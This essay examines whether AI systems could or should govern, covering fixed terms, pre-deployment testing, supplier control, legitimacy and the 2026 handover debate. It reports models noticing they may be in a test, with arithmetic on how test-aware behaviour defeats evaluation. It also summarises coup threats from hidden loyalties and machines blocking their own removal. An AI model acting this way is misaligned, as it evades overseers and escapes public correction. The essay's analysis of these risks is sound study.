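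Values could still change as the systems learned about new situations. The institution could reduce this by running an unchanged copy of the original system for important decisions. It could also ask many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority, or forbid the systems to consider ideas that might change their values. At the extreme, it could stop philosophy and technological progress. To protect itself from outsiders, it would need overwhelming economic and military strength, which it might get if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up.

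*AGI and Lock-in* claims that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. It also makes the large assumption that people will find a reliable way to give AI systems the values they intend. The same methods could also be used for good, to preserve democracy or a ban on dangerous weapons. But if a machine built in 1780 had perfectly preserved its founders' values, women would probably still be unable to vote under it.

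A fixed term can keep some of the benefits of stability without permanence. Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar for human governments in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and argued that every constitution and law should expire by then. Madison replied that regular expiry would encourage factions, unsettle property and risk a period with no government.

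A fixed term helps mainly by changing what happens when people disagree. Suppose a legislature of 100 members has put a machine in charge of taxation.

| Rule | Votes that can keep the machine | Votes that can end its term |
|---|---|---|
| It stays until 60 members vote to remove it | 41 | 60 |
| It leaves after ten years unless 51 vote to renew it | 51 | 50 |
| It leaves after ten years unless 60 vote to renew it | 60 | 41 |

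The first rule lets a minority keep a bad machine in office indefinitely, while the third lets a minority remove a good one. The third seems wiser for an untested machine with great power, since a country can reappoint a good machine later but may be unable to undo what a bad one has done. It works only if the machine can't influence the vote or block its own removal, and if enough people still know how to run the tax system without it. A country that dismissed all its tax officials in the first year would find it very hard to let the machine's ten-year term expire.

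### Testing a machine before trusting it

People would want to know how an AI would govern before they gave it a term in office. They can test it much more thoroughly than a human candidate, by running it through thousands of invented crises and reading its written reasoning. But recent reviews of AI models show that such tests are far from a guarantee of how it would behave in office.

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of their training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not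 confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This kind of reassurance depends on a model being unable to do much harm, so it doesn't carry over to an artificial ruler. A machine able to run a country would have both the ability and the access to do serious harm. Evidence that it was safe would therefore have to show that its aims were good.

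Another weakness of testing a machine's aims is that the machine may detect the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in a test of whether it had the aims its developers intended.

Suppose a different machine never abuses its power when it suspects a test, but does so in 10% of other cases. If it suspected none of 100 tests, it would have about a 0.003% chance of passing them all (0.9¹⁰⁰). If it suspected 96 of them, only the other four could reveal the abuse, and its chance of passing them all would be about 66% (0.9⁴). If it kept suspecting 96% of tests, the testers would need about 1,000 to reduce that chance to 1.5%.

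The Institute's figure doesn't show that Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. A machine that was equally suspicious in real work might also behave well there. But an evaluator who sees only good behaviour can't easily tell these cases apart. More realistic tests would help, as would better ways of examining what happens inside the model. Evaluators could also start a machine on decisions with real but limited consequences and extend its powers slowly, though it could behave well only until those powers were worth having.

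### Who stands behind the machine?

Even a machine that passed every test might behave differently after somebody updated it. Most governments would buy such a machine or have one built, as Albania did with Diella, and its builders would know how to alter it.

An American court has treated this kind of influence as a danger. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August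 a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The worry about suppliers is reasonable, whatever one thinks of the designation. A company that could change how a machine interpreted tax law would have a residual right of control that nobody had voted to give it. But if only the government could alter the machine, a president who wanted to use it against opponents would no longer need to persuade an outside company. Letting nobody alter the machine would avoid both problems, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting its mistakes.

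A country could divide the power by requiring the government, the supplier and a court to approve each update and publish a record of what changed. Like Sah's reviewers in a hierarchy, they would block some urgent repairs along with harmful changes. Buying machines from several suppliers would also make it harder for one company to control everything, provided the machines didn't all depend on the same underlying model.

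### Officials who refuse

The people inside a government are also a safeguard. The writer Jordan Fisher argues that they can refuse orders and expose abuse, and that a government loses this protection when it replaces them with machines. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating him. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals helped cause such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new one. Nixon left office the following August.

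An illegal plan usually needs the help of many people. Suppose it needs 50 officials, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that all 50 go along with it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If machines that always obey replace 47 of them, the chance that the other three go along is 86%. In practice, officials can make one another more afraid or more courageous, so their choices aren't independent, but a plan that needs fewer people is generally easier to keep secret.

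In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this argument to the seizure of a whole state. Coups have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could do their work instead. Davidson and colleagues describe three main dangers. Leaders could order openly loyal AI systems to break the law. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public. Or a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI for planning, persuasion or weapons. The second danger is the hardest to deal with after the fact, because every office using the same model might start working for the plotters at the same time.

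Officials can refuse for bad reasons too. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a school that a court had ordered to admit them. A government whose staff could never obstruct it could have carried out the court's order more quickly. Officials' ability to refuse is therefore a valuable safeguard only if they are more likely to resist serious abuses than good reforms, which is probably true in many countries but not all.

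Machines might also be able to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them not to. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman". The law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. A law-following agent would have some advantages over Richardson's successors. Nobody could threaten its family or offer it a promotion, and it could check every order, not just those that reached a principled official.

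This is a good reply to the claim that automation must produce perfectly obedient servants. It would make the simplest abuses, such as ordering a tax agency to harass a political rival, much harder. But 50 copies of one model don't provide 50 independent chances of refusal, because an argument that persuades one copy that an order is lawful will probably persuade the rest. Whoever can retrain the model might also remove the restraint, so someone would still need to watch the people who control updates.

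A machine that follows the law also depends on the law being worth following. In March 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The government had arrested or driven out many opposition deputies, and armed Nazis surrounded the building during the vote. A machine that checked only whether the act had the required majority would have enforced the cabinet's decrees. To refuse, it would have needed the authority to judge that the vote was not free, and with that authority it could also wrongly reject a fair vote.

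## Would people have a duty to obey it?

Legitimacy is the moral standing by which a government may rule and, on many accounts, may demand obedience. The armed Nazis around the German parliament in 1933 could force people to comply with the Enabling Act, but they couldn't supply legitimacy or make it wrong to disobey. An artificial government might also lack legitimacy, even if it governed well.

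Suppose a country has solved every design problem, so the machine that governs it has sound aims, makes fewer mistakes than any cabinet and can't be bribed. It orders Rosa, a baker, to pay £400 towards flood defences. The defences are worth building and her share is fair, so she has a good reason to contribute. If she also had a duty to obey, she would have to pay because the machine ordered it, even if she thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

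### Government by results

The American philosopher Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that a vote is a small share of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power except as a means to just results. In his view, democracy is justified where it produces better results than any feasible alternative. By the same argument, a machine would be judged only by its results, and would be preferable to democracy if they were better.

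Jason Brennan reaches a similar position in *Against Democracy* (2016) by comparing voters to a jury. A defendant could fairly complain if the jurors had ignored the evidence or convicted out of dislike. Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint when ignorant or prejudiced voters choose their government, and he has proposed several ways to give knowledge more weight. In one, everybody votes and takes a short quiz about politics, which people would still have to write, and statisticians estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had known the answers. Suppose 60% of people who fail the quiz support a tariff, compared with 30% of otherwise similar people who pass, and four voters in five fail. The tariff wins an ordinary vote with 54%, but loses with 30% after the adjustment.

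Neither argument shows why Rosa should do as the machine tells her when she disagrees. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a reason in the 1980s. He argued that an authority is legitimate for a person if following its orders would lead her to do what she has reason to do more reliably than her own judgement would.

Suppose Rosa has to decide each morning of the flood season whether the road to her bakery is safe. She is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right about 89% of the time (0.285 out of 0.32). If she obeyed it only when she agreed with it, she would lose the benefit of its better judgement.

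But Raz's account supports a duty to obey only for some people and on some matters. A flood engineer who judges roads as well as the machine does would have no reason of this kind to obey it about roads. Raz also allowed that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Choosing a husband is an obvious example, and a country's citizens might think the same about choosing their laws.

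The results-based view also depends on what counts as a result. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that taking part in public life makes people more capable and less selfish, and that even a perfect despot would leave them passive. If he was right, a machine might build better flood defences and still leave its citizens less capable and more selfish. Arneson can count this loss against the machine, but he would have to accept the machine if its other benefits were large enough.

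### What makes it the boss?

Rosa might admit that the machine is right about the flood defences and still refuse its order. David Estlund puts her objection in one line of *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He divides the case for rule by the wise into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on who made them.
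2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
3. The people who know better should therefore have authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts the first claim and is willing to grant the second, but he says the third doesn't follow. A doctor may know what a patient should eat and still have no right to give the patient orders. Estlund believes political power needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept, and that reasonable people will never agree on who is wise. He defends democracy because it tends to make better decisions than chance would and can be justified to every reasonable person.

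It is hard to decide which points of view are reasonable. If everyone's view counts, no government passes the test, because anarchists reject even democracy. If the test excludes people who distrust a thoroughly tested machine, the machine may pass. Estlund would probably count their views as reasonable, since a Catholic and a socialist could both accept that the machine was accurate about floods and still reasonably doubt its judgement about justice.

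Brennan accepts that knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to rule, but makes the weaker claim that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling. This avoids Estlund's objection, but it only rules out incompetent rulers and doesn't establish who should replace them.

Estlund also allows that authority can exist without consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured, and he answers that he never agreed to take orders. It would be wrong for him to refuse to agree, so Estlund thinks he is bound as if he had agreed. A machine that could coordinate the response to a pandemic might have authority in the same way. But the attendant's authority covers one task and lasts only until the ambulances arrive. It would be much harder to show that people would be wrong to refuse a machine authority over everything for the rest of their lives.

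### An equal share

Other philosophers think the machine would wrong people by taking away their equal share in authority. Thomas Christiano argues for this in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He says justice requires a society to treat people's interests as equally important, in a way that they can see for themselves. People disagree about what this involves, and everyone is fallible and biased towards their own point of view. So if a few people decide for the rest, the rest can't be sure that their interests count equally, whereas anyone can see that votes are equal.

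This argument assumes that the rulers are biased, and the perfect machine isn't. It would still have to let people see that it treated them equally, and they would disagree about what equal treatment is. The simulated tax planner that maximised income times equality ignored the richest worker's income. A rich citizen under such a planner could check every calculation and still think that it treated some people as unimportant.

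Niko Kolodny gives a different reason for equality in *Rule Over None* (2014). He thinks people have a claim not to be one another's inferiors, and that democracy respects this claim by giving nobody more opportunity than anyone else to influence decisions. This is a strong objection to giving graduates extra votes, but a weaker one to the machine, because if nobody has any influence, nobody has more than anyone else. A fair lottery would also meet this standard for the same reason.

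If a company or a ruling party can alter the machine, Kolodny's objection applies in full, because everybody else is subordinate to whoever holds that power. If nobody can alter it, people might think of it as something like the weather, which has power over them without making them inferior to it, although the machine, unlike the weather, can bill and imprison them. Whether Rosa could be the machine's inferior probably depends on whether it is the kind of thing that can look down on her, and philosophers disagree about that.

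A population can also object to outside rule even when all its members are equally powerless. Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippine campaign for independence from the United States, said he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. He thought Filipinos as a group should govern the Philippines, so better American administrators would not have answered his objection. Quezon added that a bad Filipino government could be changed, so his argument was partly about results. The rest was about self-determination, which became the central issue when people in the AI industry argued about machine rule in 2026.

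### Decisions people can't follow

Machines could damage a government's legitimacy well before anyone put them in charge. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that algocracy, government in which algorithms make or structure public decisions, threatens legitimacy even when the decisions are good. His reason is that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and algorithms increasingly make public decisions in ways people can't follow. If a model with billions of parameters calculated Rosa's tax bill, she could appeal, but neither she nor the appeal judge could say which step was wrong.

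Danaher doubts that any remedy will work well. A country could refuse to use the algorithms, but it would give up their benefits, and officials who saw them working elsewhere would find them hard to resist. It could require a person to review each decision, but the reviewer would often understand too little to do more than approve it. It could try to improve people's abilities, or give each citizen an AI assistant to interpret the system. Danaher thinks such technology may come too late or help too little, and a citizen who relies on an assistant has to trust another algorithm.

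Danaher's requirement is too strong if it means that every citizen must understand every decision, but reasonable if it means that some people independent of the government must be able to. Under existing governments, few people have read their country's tax law, but accountants, journalists and opposition politicians do read it, and they tell everyone else when something is wrong with it.

Seth Lazar, another philosopher, has defended a requirement of this kind, under which the public is owed an explanation, not only the person a decision affects. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025), he separates three questions about any use of power: what it is for, how people exercise it, and who exercises it. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a legitimate purpose, since governments may reclaim money they have overpaid. It failed on the second question because it made people disprove debts calculated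 from their average income, and on the third because the law gave officials no power to raise debts that way. The perfect machine would do very well on the first question and could do well on the second, but the answer to the third doesn't depend on its abilities.

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt find that writers on automated decisions often skip the third question and confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, fairness, accuracy or efficiency. They examine three standard accounts of a state's legitimacy, based on consent, on reasons everyone could accept, and on democratic authorisation, and conclude that none of them can yet be used to determine when an automated system is legitimate. Democratic authorisation seems the most promising for ordinary systems, because a parliament can authorise a speed camera and voters can replace the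 parliament. It is much less clear that a parliament could authorise its own permanent replacement, because the next generation of voters could not withdraw the permission.

### The case for handover

In 2026 these questions became a public dispute about handover, the transfer of final political authority from humans to AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended handover that October in *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at their expense. Supporters of handover put human interests first, and think that AI systems that reliably share those interests might serve them best by being in control.

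Alexander describes five versions, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Teslo (2026) quotes from the last in *Handing over humanity*. If people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that a godlike AI was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's by asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

This argument treats government mainly as a service, for which a citizen might well want the best provider. But customers choose what they want done and can change providers, whereas a godlike AI with that instruction would itself decide what to do and whether people could replace it. The argument also requires someone to be satisfied that the AI is aligned. If "our own satisfaction" means the satisfaction of the engineers who built it, most of humanity has no part in the decision. If it means everyone's,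 the world would need a fair way to decide, probably a vote.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, makes a longer case. The essay is a personal guest post by a blogger who was visiting Forethought, the organisation that published *AGI and Lock-in*. Its main argument has three premises:

1. AI systems could become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent and much faster.
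2. Rapid progress in AI will force decisions that are too difficult and too urgent for people, and mistakes could ruin civilisation.
3. The best decision-makers should make the most important decisions.

The essay concludes that people should eventually hand over most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, but only after finding strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming and testing them on smaller jobs, such as running a company. The systems should also be good at philosophy and willing to revise their values. Otherwise, the essay warns, they might preserve the moral mistakes of the twenty-first century.

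Estlund rejects the third premise, and the essay relies on very large stakes to support it. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future in which no moral values guide most decisions would have less than a tenth of the value of a compromise between reasonable moral theories, which would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. If the best future is worth 100, the unguided one is worth less than 1. A handover with a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of a worthless one would then be worth more than twice as much as leaving people in charge. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble. But with numbers like these, almost any complaint about legitimacy looks too small to matter, so the guesses need far better support than they have.

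The essay also compares handover to electing representatives, since voters already let other people decide for them. But the comparison leaves out the next election, when a politician who promised better decisions still has to give up the office if voters disagree.

### Votes for machines

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the complaint that handing government over to AI would disenfranchise people. One reply is Arneson's view that the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them. Another is a compromise in which people keep control of nearby resources while AI governs distant parts of space. This would leave people in charge of the things they care about most, as long as the AI kept to the agreement.

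One reply is that keeping people in charge might disenfranchise more beings than handing power to AI would. Future AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and they may vastly outnumber people. A liberal society could give them political rights. They would then soon make nearly all the decisions, and the society would still be a democracy.

Even if such systems do have moral claims, this plan has a practical problem because programs, unlike people, can be copied. If the world's eight billion people shared the vote with 80 billion copies of AI systems, the copies would have 91% of the votes. Whoever could afford the most computers could make the most voters, and copies of the same system would tend to vote the same way. Giving each distinct system one vote would limit this, but then somebody would have to decide how different two systems must be to count as two.

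Pope Leo XIV objected to such rights on other grounds. He told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. If a machine wrongly orders an arrest, it can't feel shame or be jailed, and its owners would be glad to let it take the blame.

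The risk is real but avoidable. Companies are legal persons, yet courts can still punish their directors, and a law that gave AI systems rights could likewise hold particular people responsible for what the systems did. That becomes harder as the systems gain independence, because it seems unfair to punish somebody for a decision they could neither foresee nor prevent, and if people handed over government completely, nobody would be left to hold responsible.

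### Self-determination

Teslo, a writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, brought the dispute to a wider audience in November. She describes somebody at a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it better than everyone dying. Going by her own impression rather than a survey, Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some version of handover to AI.

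She objects that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. This objection depends on people having a meaningful say now, which a supporter of handover might deny. In a country with 50 million voters, Rosa would lose very little influence by losing her vote.

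Teslo (2026) argues in *Building an unpopular world* that people also have leverage through their work and their place in institutions, and she fears that AI will slowly take it away. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff hospitals and serve in armies, so even a government that ignores elections has to worry about strikes and refusals. A government run by machines might not need people for any of this. Rosa would then lose both her vote and the leverage she had because the government needed her bread and taxes.

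The quarrel then reached the heads of the AI companies. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Proponents compared this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, so the comparison is a much better argument for letting machines carry out decisions than for letting them choose a society's aims.

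Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports Amodei's view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government.

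Whether the comparison with autocracy holds depends on why one opposes autocrats. Arneson would oppose them because they usually govern badly, a reason that doesn't apply if the machine governs well. Amodei's argument therefore depends on Quezon's view that self-government has value even when somebody else would govern better. Mills reports an earlier remark by Amodei that people will often want to "stay in charge" of decisions that AI would make better, which fits this view.

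Amodei separates governing society from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested, as one possibility among several, a future economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". The essay added that these judgements could derive from human values. Most tasks fall clearly on one side of Amodei's distinction, but this one doesn't, because deciding who gets what is much of what governments do.

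The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he could find to a contradiction was a 2023 company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which he doubts the company fully approved.

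Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, makes a more basic objection that also applies to Amodei's rivals. Companies are racing to build machines that could replace human workers, and nobody voted for this. Voters rarely approve inventions in advance, and few people think the steam engine needed a vote. But the builders of steam engines didn't expect them to take over the government. A company that believes its product could do so has a much weaker excuse for not asking voters first.

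### Is there an alternative?

Most leaders in the industry now say they oppose handover. Castro reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "terrible idea" in November. Mowshowitz doesn't like the idea either, but argues that its opponents have no plan of their own. Every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

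Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping dangerous systems weaker than trustworthy ones. He accepts that this would fail if AI development continues on its current path. It needs a limit on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Competition makes this harder, because a company or country that lets AI make more of its decisions may overtake those that wait for human approval.

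Mowshowitz's argument about what is possible does not directly show what people would owe the machine. A traveller who hands a purse to an armed robber because there is no alternative acts sensibly, but has no duty to hand over a second purse found later in a coat pocket. Necessity can sometimes create authority, as it does for the flight attendant after the crash, but the attendant didn't cause the crash. Companies that built superintelligence after warning that nobody could control it would have a weak case for saying that everyone must now accept its rule.

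Mowshowitz's weakest premise is probably that every other arrangement would collapse. People have kept some unstable arrangements going for a long time through constant effort. Countries with nuclear weapons have avoided using them in war since 1945, for example, though luck seems to have played a part. Even if he is right, his own exception, not building the machine, would still avoid the question of whether to obey it.

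### What the public wants

The newest survey suggests that most Americans would refuse. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked just over 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies call successes. Teslo published the main results on 28 November 2026. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Subject | Result |
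|---|---|
| Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
| An AI-run future | 67% view it negatively |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them |
| Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would do so |

Opposition to legal rights for machines is a particular problem for the plan to hand over government by letting machines vote, because the voters who would have to approve the plan strongly oppose it. But the survey can't settle whether a machine government would be legitimate, because popularity doesn't determine legitimacy. A fair court, for example, can be legitimate even when it is unpopular. For Arneson, public hostility matters mainly because people who hate their government are harder to govern. But for those who think political authority needs democratic approval, a machine that took power against the wishes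 of two thirds of the public would have no claim to obedience, however well it governed.

Older European surveys found more support. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national MPs and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In the European countries, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, but 69% of people in Britain and 60% of Americans were against. In the university's 2019 survey of eight European countries, only 25% favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country.

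Support may have risen between the two surveys, but the questions were also very different. The 2021 question proposed having fewer politicians as well as an AI, so people could have said yes just because they disliked politicians. Both surveys also came before ChatGPT, when most respondents had never had a conversation with the kind of machine they were judging.
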